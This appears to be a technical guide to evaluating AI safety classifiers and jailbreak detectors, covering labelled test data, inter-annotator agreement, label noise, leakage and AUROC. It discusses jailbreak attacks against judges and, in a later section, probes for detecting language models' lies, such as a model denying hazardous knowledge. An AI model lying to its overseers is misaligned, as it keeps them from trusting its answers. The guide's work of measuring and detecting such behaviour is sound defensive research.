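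Jailbreak detectors still depend on a prompt's form. On harmless requests inside jailbreaks, the median false positive rate was 50.4% for specialised detectors and 14.2% for general-purpose models. Lakera Guard caught 95.3% of the harmful jailbreaks but also flagged 81.9% of the harmless ones. These false positive rates apply only to harmless prompts that look like attacks, so they are a bad estimate of false alarms on ordinary traffic.

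### What heuristics are good for

One reason to keep heuristics is their low cost. Helm and colleagues describe their keyword rule as "deterministic, free, and instantaneous". They ran it on about 215,000 answers, but could afford to run the LLM judge on only a sample when they compared the models. A rule also always produces the same result for the same text, and anyone can read the keyword list to see why the rule flagged a text.

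Rules work best when the target is an exact pattern. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models 15 biology prompts that any well-aligned model should refuse. Their rule searches the first 600 characters of each answer for strong refusal phrases. It also counts the fixed marker that a provider returns when its own filter blocks an answer. A learned classifier would add expense without detecting that marker any better.

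They checked the rule on 150 other items against a council of LLM judges, and the two agreed on 97.3%. All four disagreements were hedged refusals that the rule had missed. The judges were models rather than people, but if the pattern holds, the rule slightly undercounts refusals, so a model that scores 100% on it probably did refuse every time.

A learned classifier doesn't always detect refusals better than string matching. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) measured how often models wrongly refuse harmless prompts, and used string matching because Cao and colleagues had found it close to human judgement on the same test set. Llama Guard 3 usually gave lower refusal rates for the fine-tuned models, which is unsurprising because it was trained to detect harm and a needless refusal is harmless.

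The exception was the base model, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions. String matching found refusals in 0.4% of its answers and Llama Guard 3 found them in 3.2%, probably because a base model doesn't use the standard refusal phrases. A phrase list that works well today can fail in the same way when a developer retrains a model to decline more politely, and the only visible sign would be a drop in the measured refusal rate.

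## Building labelled test data for a safety classifier

To notice a failure like that, a team needs verdicts that don't depend on the signal it is checking. In practice this means asking people to read and label a sample of texts. The work has a natural order:

1. Write down what counts as harmful.
2. Collect the items.
3. Have at least two people label them separately.
4. Measure how often they agree, and settle the disagreements.
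5. Divide the items into a training set, a tuning set and a test set.
6. Choose the threshold on the tuning set.
7. Run the classifier on the test set once.

If somebody else trained the classifier, the tuning and test sets are enough. Many misleading results come from mixing up these steps, for example by choosing the threshold after seeing the test scores or using another classifier to decide which items people should label.

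### Deciding what counts as harmful

The label definition must specify which text it applies to. Wu and Wei (2026) built six large datasets for training probes in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*. Every example in their jailbreak dataset ends with the same refusal from the assistant, but half are labelled "harmful" because the label describes the request. An output guard that correctly passes all of these refusals would have a measured recall of zero on this dataset.

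The definition also has to cover the grey area between refusing and helping. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), a study of LLM judges, used a scale from 1 (an explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance) and counted everything from 3 (some relevant information with a lot of caveats) up as harmful. The labellers judged whether the model was going along with the request, so malicious code could count as harmful even if it would never run. A team that cares mainly about real damage might reasonably label such code harmless, and a classifier tuned to one definition will seem to make mistakes when tested against the other.

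It helps to have two people label about 50 items using a draft definition, rewrite the rules they disagreed about, and then discard those items.

### Choosing which items to label

Harmful items are rare in real traffic. The assistant with 1,000,000 requests a day receives 1,000 harmful ones, so a random sample of 10,000 requests would contain about ten. Teams therefore look for harmful items in public datasets, deliberate attacks, or items that another classifier has flagged. Labelling only flagged items saves a lot of work, but it changes what the results mean.

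*A Coin Flip for Safety* concludes that automated judges perform close to chance in adversarial settings. The researchers attacked four open models, using 100 harmful requests and five attack methods. They scored all the answers with one judge, a fine-tuned version of StrongREJECT, and people labelled 6,642 of the answers that scored above 0.5. The researchers then compared four other judges, including Llama Guard 3, with the human labels. On a subset of 2,746 answers, half of them harmful, the judges' average accuracy was only slightly above 50%. One of them, JailJudge, had an AUROC between 0.48 and 0.64 on answers from Llama 3.1, depending on the attack.

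But the labellers saw only answers that the first judge had flagged as harmful. This left out easy cases, such as flat refusals. The remaining answers were either harmful or wrongly flagged, and other judges with similar training probably find the wrongly flagged ones difficult too.

A made-up example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose an attack produces 10,000 answers, of which 9,000 are plain refusals that any judge scores low. The first judge flags the other 1,000, and 220 of these are harmful. If a second judge has an AUROC of 0.55 on the flagged answers, its AUROC on all 10,000 is

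(9,000 × 1 + 780 × 0.55) / 9,780 = 0.96

because most pairs now match a harmful answer with a refusal. The same judge is nearly useless on one set of answers and very good on the other.

A human check in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (Bosco and Srinivasan, 2026) fits this explanation. The paper used Llama Guard 3 as its main judge, and two human raters agreed with its automated judge 94.8% of the time. Its attacks and models were different, though, so selection may not explain the whole gap.

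The percentages in *A Coin Flip for Safety* also appear to be swapped. It gives 1,437 harmful answers as 78% of the total and 5,205 harmless ones as 22%, but 1,437 / 6,642 is 21.6%. The counts are almost certainly right, because the paper also says that the number of answers falls from level 1 of the scale to level 5. If it does, the three harmful levels can hold at most 60% of the answers, which rules out 78%.

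The paper's other main finding, that attack success rates are inflated, is better supported, because a success rate counts only the answers a judge has flagged. People found only about 22% of the first judge's flagged answers harmful. To correct for false alarms, the paper multiplies the success rate by the judge's precision. In one comparison, an attack called Best-of-N, which can try 10,000 variations of a request, had the highest success rate before this correction and the lowest after it. The correction can't add successes that the judge missed, since nobody labelled those.

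### How many items are enough

Suppose a classifier raises no false alarms on *n* harmless test items. If its real false positive rate is *p*, and the items are independent, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)^n. The largest *p* that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the classifier raises no false alarms on 3,000 harmless items, its false positive rate is at most 0.1%, with 95% confidence. For the assistant, that would allow up to 999 false alarms a day. With 300 items, the bound is 1%, or 9,990 false alarms a day. If the classifier raises one false alarm, the team needs about 4,740 items to establish the 0.1% bound.

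The rule of three also shows why recall is hard to measure on real traffic. In the running example, the classifier flags 900 harmful requests and misses 100, which are hidden among 989,110 unflagged requests. If the team labels a random 3,000 of the unflagged requests, it has about a 74% chance of finding no harmful ones. In that case, the rule gives an upper bound of 0.1% harmful, or about 990 of the unflagged requests. Even after labelling 3,000 requests, the team would know only that recall could be anywhere from 48% to 100%. To find about 30 of the missed requests, it would have to label roughly 300,000. Most teams therefore measure recall on a collection of known harmful items. The result describes that collection, and live attackers may behave differently.

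The items also need to be independent. If a team makes 3,000 test items by writing ten paraphrases of each of 300 prompts, the classifier will tend to get all ten paraphrases of a prompt right or all ten wrong, and the real bound could be closer to 1% than to 0.1%.

Bhatti and Vaddina report a case where the number that mattered was much smaller than it looked. Four security policies for AI agents recorded no successful attacks on the same 130 episodes. After the researchers had matched the runs by model, attack template and settings, only 10 episodes were informative, so the attack success rate could still have been as high as 30.8%. (They used a two-sided interval. The one-sided bound behind the rule of three would be 25.9%.)

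### Labelling and measuring agreement

Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, describe a labelling procedure worth copying. Two of them labelled the same 1,200 model responses as refusals or non-refusals, without seeing each other's labels, the automated judge's verdicts or the name of the model. They then discussed every disagreement until they settled it, and only afterwards compared their labels with the judge's. If they had seen the judge's verdicts earlier, they might have settled close cases in its favour.

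The simplest measure of agreement is the share of items on which two people give the same label, but this can be badly misleading when harm is rare. Imagine that two people each read all 1,000,000 requests and each mark 1,000 as harmful, without picking a single request in common. They still agree on 998,000 requests, or 99.8%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that chance would produce:

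kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here chance agreement is also about 99.8%, so kappa is about zero. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement.

Chang's team had a kappa of 0.65. The three people who labelled refusals for WildGuard reached 0.72 on a version of kappa for more than two labellers, so they sometimes disagreed even on the fairly simple question of whether a model had refused.

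A team may also want to check whether its conclusion depends on whose labels it uses. Chang and colleagues tested whether models that share a pretraining run (the first and longest stage of training) are vulnerable to the same jailbreaks. They compared the correlation between such models with the correlation between models from separate runs. The difference was 0.156 with the settled labels, 0.144 and 0.124 with each author's own labels, and 0.203 with the automated judge's labels. All four figures support the same conclusion, but the judge's labels give a difference about 30% larger than the settled labels do.

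A panel of LLM judges doesn't replace the second person, because judges tend to make the same mistakes. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, when three of the four judges were wrong about an answer, the fourth was usually wrong too, with accuracy as low as 17%.

### What label errors do to the score

The quality of the reference labels limits how well a classifier can score. Bhatti and Vaddina measured this for the two automated judges in HELM Safety. The judges agree on 82.8% of answers, but with one judge's verdicts as the classifier's output and the other's as reference labels, the AUROC is only 0.746.

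Both figures can be true because most of the answers are harmless. Suppose that judge B calls 240 of 1,000 answers harmful, and that judge A flags 141 of these and 73 of the other 760. The judges agree on 141 + 687 = 828 answers. Against B's labels, though, A has a recall of only 58.8% and a false positive rate of 9.6%. When a signal has just two values, its AUROC is the average of its recall and (1 − its false positive rate), which is 0.746 here. (The counts are invented to match the published figures.)

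Bhatti and Vaddina point out that a classifier could score 1.0 against either judge by copying it perfectly, so 0.746 isn't a ceiling for classifiers. But if a team builds a perfect copy of judge A and an auditor tests it against judge B, it will score 0.746. Changing the judge also changed which of the 44 models ranked safest.

If the share of wrong labels is known, its effect on AUROC follows from simple arithmetic. Let *a* be the share of items labelled harmful that are really harmless, and *b* the share of items labelled harmless that are really harmful. Let *A* be the true AUROC. A measured AUROC compares random pairs, with one item from each label, and there are four kinds of pair:

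| Item labelled harmful is really | Item labelled harmless is really | Share of pairs | Chance that the first scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| harmful | harmless | (1 − a)(1 − b) | A |
| harmless | harmless | a(1 − b) | 0.5 |
| harmful | harmful | (1 − a)b | 0.5 |
| harmless | harmful | ab | 1 − A |

Multiplying the last two columns and adding up the rows gives

measured AUROC − 0.5 = (1 − a − b) × (true AUROC − 0.5)

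*Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation* (Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues, 2015) proves an equivalent formula. With a = 0.10 and b = 0.05, a perfect classifier scores 0.5 + 0.85 × 0.5 = 0.925. A classifier that scores 0.90 on the same labels has a true AUROC of about 0.97. If a classifier scores 0.97 on these labels, either the labels are better than the team thought or the classifier makes the same mistakes as the labellers.

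When harm is rare, *a*, the share of "harmful" labels that are wrong, can be very different from the labeller's error rate. Suppose someone labels all of the assistant's 1,000,000 requests, recognises all 1,000 harmful ones, and wrongly marks 1% of the harmless ones as harmful. Of the 10,990 requests labelled harmful, 9,990 are then harmless, so *a* is 91%, and a perfect classifier would have a measured AUROC of about 0.55. If a team can have only some items read a second time, it should start with the ones labelled harmful.

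The formula holds only if the errors are unrelated to the classifier's scores, so that a mislabelled harmless item scores like any other harmless item. But real label errors tend to be borderline cases. If the classifier is perfect and every wrong label falls on an item at the border between harmful and harmless, the two middle rows of the table have a chance of about 1 instead of 0.5, and the measured AUROC is 1 − ab = 0.995. The formula is too pessimistic here. It is far too optimistic if the classifier learned from the same faulty labels, as did the one that imitated a keyword list, whose measured AUROC was 1.0 when its true AUROC was 0.795.

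*Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) proves that, for a broad class of labelling errors that depend on the item, the scoring rule that ranks best against the faulty labels also ranks best against the true ones. This helps a team train a classifier on imperfect labels, but the team can't use it to work out how far the measured AUROC is from the true one.

### Keeping test items out of the training data

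Leakage occurs when a test item also appears in the training data, so the classifier may remember the answer. *Chasing Shadows* (2025) lists leakage as a pitfall in 57% of the papers it reviewed on language models and security, including cases where a model's training data may have contained a public benchmark. In the paper's tests on models that look for security flaws in code, adding 20% of the test set to the training data raised F1, a score that combines precision and recall, by 0.08 to 0.11.

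Exact copies are easy to find by hashing, which gives identical texts the same short code. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) hashed every text and confirmed that no hash appeared on both sides of its random split. But changing a single letter changes the hash, so this check misses paraphrases.

*Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) is stricter. It groups each rewritten prompt with its original and any near-duplicates, then assigns the whole group to one side of the split. It counts two texts as near-duplicates if their Jaccard similarity, the number of elements they share divided by the number that appear in either, reaches a cutoff of 0.8. Counting words, "how do I pick a lock" and "how do I pick a padlock" share five of seven, or 0.71, so the cutoff alone could miss such a pair, and it is important to record where each rewrite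 came from. *Not Safe for All* (2026) likewise always keeps each prompt and its five dialect versions on the same side.

Even with no duplicates, the training and test items may come from the same datasets, and each dataset has its own style. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) tested how this affects probes that detect jailbreaks, harmful requests and prompt injections (instructions that an attacker hides in data for an AI agent to read), using about 105,000 texts from 18 datasets. In ordinary cross-validation, which trains on four fifths of the mixed texts and tests on the rest, a probe on Llama 3.1 had an AUROC of 0.996. When Fomin instead tested on each dataset after training only on the others, AUROC fell to 0.912. For three other models, it fell by between 0.080 and 0.165.

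The likely reason is that many of these datasets contain only attacks or only harmless texts, so recognising the dataset is enough to get the label right. A classifier trained to identify the source dataset from the same activations was right 89.1% of the time. But Fomin doesn't claim to have proved this, and AUROC hardly changed when he removed 14 features that seemed to work as shortcuts.

The drop also varied so much between datasets that the average was a poor guide to individual results. Accuracy fell from 94.5% to 69.1% on one dataset and from 97.9% to 96.7% on another. When the InjecAgent dataset was left out of training, the probe on Llama 3.1 caught 98.9% of its attacks, while a probe on a small Qwen model caught none.

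Part of the fall to 0.912 may come from how Fomin calculated the figure. Eleven of the datasets have only one label, so AUROC can't be calculated on them individually, and he pooled the scores from all the separately trained probes. If one probe generally scores texts higher than another, its harmless texts can outrank the other's attacks, even if each probe ranks its own texts well. Bhatti and Vaddina avoid this by calculating AUROC within each test group and averaging the results. But such shifts in the scores would also affect a team that used a single threshold for all its traffic.

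Whether to leave whole sources or topics out of training depends on what the classifier will meet in use. The word-based predictor that Bhatti and Vaddina tested had an AUROC of 0.856 with a random split, but 0.651 on unfamiliar categories of request. They argue that the higher figure is legitimate for a product whose future requests come from the same categories. Attackers have good reason to try something new, so the lower figure is probably the better guide for most safety classifiers. Ideally a team would report both.

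Holding out sources can leave the test set unbalanced. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* also trained on four sources and tested on five others, but 97% of the 3,296 test items were jailbreaks. Only about 100 were harmless, so by the rule of three, even zero false positives among them couldn't show that the true rate is below about 3%.

### Comparing with a word count

A word-count baseline is a simple classifier that uses only the words in a text, not their order. It takes minutes to train. If it does almost as well as the safety classifier, the test can't show that the safety classifier relies on anything more than vocabulary.

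*What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) ran this check on tests for detectors that decide whether a text complies with a written policy. The baseline was not given the policy, so it couldn't judge compliance. It still had an AUROC of 0.982 on DynaBench and 0.957 on AIReg-Bench, whose labels come from human experts. Good labels don't help if the compliant and non-compliant texts use different words for reasons unrelated to compliance.

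The DynaBench figure came from training and testing the baseline on different parts of the test set. The baseline scored close to chance on the test set when it was trained on the benchmark's official training data instead. The giveaway words were specific to the test set, so a detector that had never trained on those texts may not have used them. A high baseline is a reason to distrust the test, but it doesn't prove that a particular classifier used the shortcut.

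Individual words are sometimes valid evidence for a label, as slurs are for toxicity. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.90 to 0.98 for a word-count baseline on toxicity and jailbreak data, and suggests slurs and typical attack phrases as the reason. Comparing the safety classifier with this baseline shows how much the classifier adds. An AUROC of 0.97 is much less impressive when the baseline scores 0.95 than when it scores 0.60.

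Researchers can make word counts useless for predicting the label by building minimal pairs, in which a harmful and a harmless text differ only in the wording that decides the label. In one pair from Wu and Wei, the harmful request is for a printer that makes passable "twenty pound" notes at home, and the harmless one is for a printer that makes "stage money" notes. The language model Claude wrote these requests. To keep any single word from predicting the label, the researchers tracked words that kept appearing on only one side and put them on the other side in later pairs. For another dataset, they paired the same text with two different policy clauses, only one of which it violated, so a probe that detected harm in general couldn't tell the two examples apart.

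In the dataset of harmful requests, a text's label depends only on which side of the pair it was written for, so if Claude's "harmless" twin is still harmful, the label is wrong. A million examples are too many for people to check by reading. Twins are also much harder to tell apart than ordinary harmful and harmless requests, so scores on them are weak evidence of how often the classifier will raise false alarms in normal use.

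Passing the word-count check doesn't guarantee that a classifier will work well on new topics. Bosco and Srinivasan matched their harmful and harmless prompts for wording and sentence structure. A baseline that used only surface features had an AUROC of 0.54, while their best probe reached 0.99. But when they left the hardest category out of the training data, the AUROC on that category was 0.78.

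### Fixing the threshold and scoring once

The team should choose the threshold on the tuning set and write it down before anyone runs the classifier on the test set. The same goes for every other choice, such as the wording of a judge's prompt or which version to use.

The best of many results is partly luck. Suppose a team tries 20 versions of a classifier on a test set with 200 harmful items, and all 20 have a true recall of 90%. Chance will make the measured recall vary by about two percentage points either way. If the versions' errors are independent, the best of the 20 will typically show a recall of about 94%. Real versions of one classifier tend to make similar mistakes, so the effect would be smaller, but it always makes the best result look better than it should.

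Bhatti and Vaddina saw this in their own work on safety routers. Their router appeared to beat the best single model for every size of model pool when they chose the shrinkage setting λ on the test data, but never beat it when they chose λ on the training data.

If the test reveals a problem and the team fixes the classifier, the old test set becomes a tuning set and the team needs new items for the next test. It takes less work to label two or three test sets at the start, while the labellers still remember the rules, and keep the spares unseen until they are needed.

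### Validating without labels

Some teams have no labels and can't afford any, for example because they work in a language with no safety benchmark. *When No Benchmark Exists* (Gautam, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to test a scoring tool without labelled answers. It compares a model that refuses harmful requests with a copy whose internals have been edited to remove the refusals. The copy should be less safe, so a sound scoring tool should give it a lower safety score.

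In their tool, one model plays a user talking to the model under test, and a third model grades the conversation for severity. The tool averages the grades across scenarios into a score from 0 to 100. Gautam and colleagues ran it ten times on each safe model and each edited copy, using eight Norwegian scenarios. The AUROC for separating the two groups by score ranged from 0.89 to 1.00 with the graders and simulated users they considered reliable.

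A grader that fails this test is clearly broken, because it can't tell a model that refuses from one that doesn't. Passing shows much less, partly because the AUROC compares averages over whole runs, while a safety classifier has to judge one text at a time. If the grades for single conversations had an AUROC of only 0.75, averaging eight of them would raise it to about 0.97, assuming normally distributed scores and independent errors. The grader could therefore be wrong about many conversations and still separate the models almost perfectly.

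The contrast is also about as large as possible, and it consists entirely of refusals. A keyword rule that counted "I'm sorry" and "I can't" would probably pass the same test. Gautam and colleagues acknowledge that their contrast covers only differences from refusal training. They suggest running deliberately bad scoring tools through the procedure to see whether it rejects them, and a refusal counter would be a good first candidate.

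They also checked whether scores were stable, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. For safe models, a single run differed from the ten-run average by 8.3 points, and an average of nine runs differed from it by only 0.9. Because the nine runs are among the ten, the gap would shrink about ninefold for any set of ten numbers, which is almost exactly what they found. The spread of single runs suggests that the ten-run average has a standard error of three or four points. That is small enough to detect a gap of 20 points between two models, but a gap of five could easily be chance.

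## What AUROC measures

Gautam and colleagues gave their result as an AUROC, and so did most of the studies of probes described above. AUROC is a probability about random pairs of items, but the letters stand for the area under a curve, and it isn't obvious why an area should equal a probability. A test with seven items is enough to show it. (Many papers write AUC for the same quantity.)

### Drawing the curve

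Suppose a classifier gives three harmful texts the scores 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and four harmless texts the scores 0.7, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Start with a threshold so high that the classifier flags nothing, then lower it past one item at a time:

| Threshold | Newly flagged item | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| above 0.9 | none | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | harmful | 1/3 | 0 |
| 0.8 | harmful | 2/3 | 0 |
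| 0.7 | harmless | 2/3 | 1/4 |
| 0.4 | harmful | 1 | 1/4 |
| 0.3 | harmless | 1 | 2/4 |
| 0.2 | harmless | 1 | 3/4 |
| 0.1 | harmless | 1 | 1 |

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots these rows, with the false positive rate on the horizontal axis and recall on the vertical axis. Each harmful item moves the curve up by 1/3, and each harmless item moves it right by 1/4. A perfect classifier's curve goes straight up and then straight across, so the area under it is 1. If the scores are unrelated to harm, the upward and rightward steps come in random order, and the curve stays near the diagonal, with an area of about 0.5.

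In this example the area consists of four vertical strips, one for each harmless item, and each strip is 1/4 wide. The strip for the item at 0.7 is 2/3 high and the others are 1 high:

area = 1/4 × (2/3 + 1 + 1 + 1) = 11/12 ≈ 0.917

AUROC can also be calculated by counting pairs of one harmful and one harmless item. Three harmful and four harmless items make 12 pairs. The harmful items at 0.9 and 0.8 each outscore all four harmless items, and the one at 0.4 outscores all but the harmless item at 0.7. The harmful item therefore scores higher in 11 of the 12 pairs, and 11/12 is also the area under the curve.

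The two methods always agree. When the threshold reaches a harmless item, the height of the curve is the share of harmful items the classifier has already flagged, which are the ones that score above this harmless item. So each strip's area is that harmless item's share of the winning pairs. With *m* harmful and *n* harmless items:

area = sum over harmless items of (1 / n) × (harmful items scoring above it / m) = winning pairs / (m × n)

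If the harmful text at 0.4 had scored 0.3 instead, the threshold would pass a harmful and a harmless text at once, and the curve would take a diagonal step. The triangle above the diagonal has half the area of a pair, so a tie counts as half and the total would fall to 10.5/12, or 0.875.

Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, explained this equivalence to radiologists. They noted that the pair count is also the Wilcoxon statistic, which statisticians already used to test whether one group's values tend to be higher than another's. The statistic requires no assumption about how the scores are distributed.

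### Changes that leave AUROC the same

If the test set contained 1,000 copies of each harmless text, there would be 12,000 pairs, and the harmful item would score higher in 11,000 of them. AUROC would still be 0.917, even though the share of harmful items had dropped from 43% to 0.07%. A team can therefore estimate AUROC on a balanced test set and apply it to traffic where harm is rare, provided the harmless test items resemble the harmless traffic. Precision would fall sharply, which is one reason to look at a precision-recall curve as well.

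AUROC also doesn't depend on any one threshold. The assistant's classifier, at its chosen threshold, has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%. This fixes only one point on its ROC curve. Since the curve never goes down, the area must lie between these limits:

recall × (1 − false positive rate) ≤ AUROC ≤ 1 − (1 − recall) × false positive rate

For the assistant, AUROC could be anywhere from 0.891 to 0.999. A team that knows only the AUROC is just as uncertain about recall at a particular threshold.

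Finally, any change to the scores that preserves their order leaves AUROC the same, because a pair's result depends only on which score is higher. The table shows what happens to the seven items when the pipeline flags everything at 0.5 or above:

| Scores | Recall | False positive rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2/3 | 1/4 | 0.917 |
| Divided by 10 | 0 | 0 | 0.917 |
| Halved, then 0.5 added | 1 | 1 | 0.917 |

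One of these classifiers flags nothing and another flags everything, but their AUROCs are identical. So a high AUROC is no evidence that a score of 0.9 means a 90% chance of harm. The example also explains how the false positive rate of Shire and Kim's probes could jump after a model update while their AUROC hardly moved.

AUROC depends only on the order in which scores rank the examples. A guard model's two-token score always rises with the gap between its "unsafe" and "safe" logits, so a researcher can compute AUROC from either one and get the same answer, as long as the computer doesn't round very high scores to exactly 1.

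Rounding scores can distort AUROC because it turns wins and losses into ties. In Hanley and McNeil's main example, a radiologist rated 109 CT scans, 51 of them abnormal, on a five-point scale. About a tenth of the pairs were ties. Counting pairs gave an AUROC of 0.893, while a smooth curve fitted to the same ratings gave 0.911. An LLM judge that grades from 1 to 5 has the same disadvantage when a team compares it with a guard model with continuous scores.

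The same change must also apply to every item, so pooling scores from separately trained probes, as Fomin did, can alter AUROC.

### Two bell curves

A simple model gives some idea of what different values of AUROC mean. Suppose harmless scores follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and harmful scores follow the same curve moved up by *d*. Pick one item of each kind and subtract the harmless score from the harmful one. The difference also follows a bell curve. Its mean is *d*, and because the variances of independent quantities add up, its variance is 2 and its standard deviation is √2. The harmful item wins if the difference is above zero, so

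AUROC = Φ(d / √2)

where Φ is the normal distribution function, the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value.

| Distance between the means (d) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.500 | 0.760 | 0.921 | 0.983 | 0.998 |

When AUROC is close to 1, small differences in it represent large differences between classifiers. If the assistant's classifier fits this model, a recall of 90% at a false positive rate of 1% requires *d* = 3.61, which corresponds to an AUROC of 0.995. With an AUROC of 0.95, recall at the same false positive rate would be only 50%.

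If the two groups have different standard deviations, √2 becomes the square root of the sum of their variances. Bhatti and Vaddina could therefore change the spread of their simulated scores and keep AUROC fixed by moving the means to compensate.

Real guard scores tend to cluster near 0 and 1, not in bell curves. But AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so the formula still holds if some order-preserving change, such as converting the scores back to logit gaps, would make both groups bell-shaped. The version with two different spreads is called the binormal model, and Hanley (1996), in *The Use of the 'Binormal' Model for Parametric ROC Analysis*, describes it as widely used for medical tests.

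### A sound use of AUROC

AUROC is a good choice when the question is about ranking and nobody has to act on the scores yet. In *Beyond Liars' Bench* (July 2026), Moustafa, Feser and Mai studied which of a language model's internal representations make its lies easiest to detect. They trained probes mainly on examples of fabrication, omission and exaggeration, then tested them on four other kinds of lie, such as a model denying that it knows how to do something hazardous.

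In one comparison, Moustafa and colleagues tested probes on a model's ordinary activations and on the output of a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites the activations as a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero. Researchers had hoped the autoencoder would isolate the signs of deception, but it made little difference. Averaged over seven probes, AUROC went from 0.66 to 0.67 on one kind of lie and from 0.46 to 0.42 on another. Moustafa and colleagues acknowledge that a lie detector in real use needs a strict limit on false positives, and they leave that to later work.

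Their recall figures show why a fixed threshold would have been a poor basis for the comparison. These are three of the probes, tested on the same activations and the same lies, with the default threshold of 0.5:

| Probe | AUROC | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.64 | 0.96 |
| Truth2D | 0.64 | 0.39 |
| Mass-mean | 0.62 | 0.00 |

The probes rank the answers about equally well, but their scores lie in different ranges, so a threshold of 0.5 catches nearly all the lies with one probe and none with another. The first probe's recall is less impressive than it looks, because the probe must also flag at least about a third of the honest answers. This follows from the lower limit given above, by which 0.96 × (1 − false positive rate) can't exceed 0.64.

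On denials of hazardous knowledge, the probes trained on other lies mostly had AUROCs between 0.12 and 0.19. AUROCs this far below 0.5 mean that the probes usually scored honest answers higher than lies. Reversing the scores of one logistic probe would raise its AUROC from 0.14 to 0.86, but a team would need labelled examples of this kind of lie to know to reverse them. The reversal would also lower the probe's AUROC from 0.76 to 0.24 on lies about whether the model was human or an AI.

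The possibility of reversal also weakens one of the study's conclusions. When models chose wrong answers to multiple-choice questions in a harmful context, the logistic probe's AUROC was 0.64 in a shallow layer and 0.31 in a deeper one. Moustafa and colleagues suggest that deeper layers may lose the features that probes rely on. That should have moved AUROC towards 0.5, but 0.31 is further from 0.5 than 0.64 is, so the deeper layer still separated honest from deceptive answers, in the opposite direction. A probe trained on part of this dataset, using activations from a follow-up question, also did better in the deeper layer (0.82 against 0.75). The AUROC of a probe trained on other lies measures how well that probe transfers, and it can be low even when the representation contains plenty of information.

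### How precise is an AUROC?

Moustafa and colleagues didn't carry out exhaustive significance tests, so some of their small differences may be due to chance. Hanley and McNeil provide a formula for how much AUROC would vary from one sample of test items to another. With *A* for AUROC, *m* harmful items and *n* harmless ones:

standard error = √{[A(1 − A) + (m − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (m × n)}

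Q₁ is the probability that two random harmful items both outscore one random harmless item. Q₂ is the probability that one random harmful item outscores two random harmless ones. A team can estimate both from its data or use a shortcut:

Q₁ = A / (2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A² / (1 + A)

The shortcut assumes a particular shape for the score distributions, but Hanley and McNeil tried several other shapes and found that the standard error changed little. The shortcut usually overestimated the standard error slightly, which is safer than underestimating it.

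With 100 items of each class and an AUROC of 0.95, Q₁ is 0.905, Q₂ is 0.926 and the standard error is 0.016. The 95% interval is 0.95 ± 1.96 × 0.016, or about 0.92 to 0.98. The test has 10,000 pairs, but each item appears in 100 of them, so one unusual item affects many pairs. Treating the pairs as independent would give a standard error of 0.002, about seven times too small.

The number of harmful items matters most when they are rare. For a random sample of 10,000 of the assistant's requests, with only ten or so harmful, the formula gives a standard error of 0.048 at the same AUROC, three times as large as in the balanced test of 200 items. (With bell-shaped scores of equal spread it would be about 0.03, since the shape matters more in such a lopsided sample.)

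The 95% interval in that case would run from 0.86 to 1.04, but AUROC cannot exceed 1. Estimates are skewed towards 0.5 when AUROC is close to 1, so Hanley and McNeil recommend an asymmetric interval. The formula fails when AUROC is exactly 1, because it gives a standard error of zero even with only three items in each class.

Detecting a small difference between two good classifiers takes a lot of data. By Hanley and McNeil's calculations, a team that wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference between AUROCs of 0.95 and 0.975 needs 457 harmful and 457 harmless items for each classifier, assuming separate samples and a one-sided test at the 5% level. The team can usually use fewer items if both classifiers score the same ones, because an unusually hard sample tends to lower both AUROCs. These calculations don't account for wrong labels or for traffic that differs from the test items.

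### Hand's objection

Even with unlimited data, AUROC may not be a fair way to compare classifiers. Hand (2009), in *Measuring classifier performance*, argued that it is "fundamentally incoherent" as a measure of what a classifier's mistakes cost. The argument goes like this:

1. The relative cost of a missed harmful item and a false alarm depends on the problem, and is the same whichever classifier the team uses.
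2. Once the team knows the relative cost, it should choose the threshold that makes the total cost lowest.
3. Teams often don't know the relative cost in advance, so a fair measure should average the lowest total cost over a range of plausible values.
4. AUROC is equivalent to an average of this kind.
5. But the weight it places on each relative cost depends on how the classifier's own scores are distributed.
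6. So AUROC judges different classifiers by different standards.

The algebra behind the link between AUROC and cost is short. Let *c* be a false alarm's share of the combined cost of one false alarm and one miss, so that *c* = 0.1 means a miss costs nine times as much. Let *h* be the share of harmful items. The cost per item at a given threshold is

c × (1 − h) × false positive rate + (1 − c) × h × (1 − recall)

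The cheapest policy is to flag an item when its probability of harm exceeds *c*. If higher scores always mean a higher probability of harm, each threshold is therefore the best one for a particular *c*, namely the probability of harm at that score. Now average the cost over all thresholds, pairing each with its own *c* and weighting it by the share of items that have that score. The result is

average cost = 2h(1 − h) × (1 − AUROC)

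An invented example shows why the weights matter. Two classifiers each give only a flag or no flag, and a team tests them on 100 harmful and 100 harmless items:

| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful items flagged | 75 | 50 |
| Harmless items flagged | 25 | 0 |
| AUROC | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Total cost if a miss costs 2 and a false alarm 1 | 75 | 100 |
| Total cost if a miss costs 1 and a false alarm 2 | 75 | 50 |

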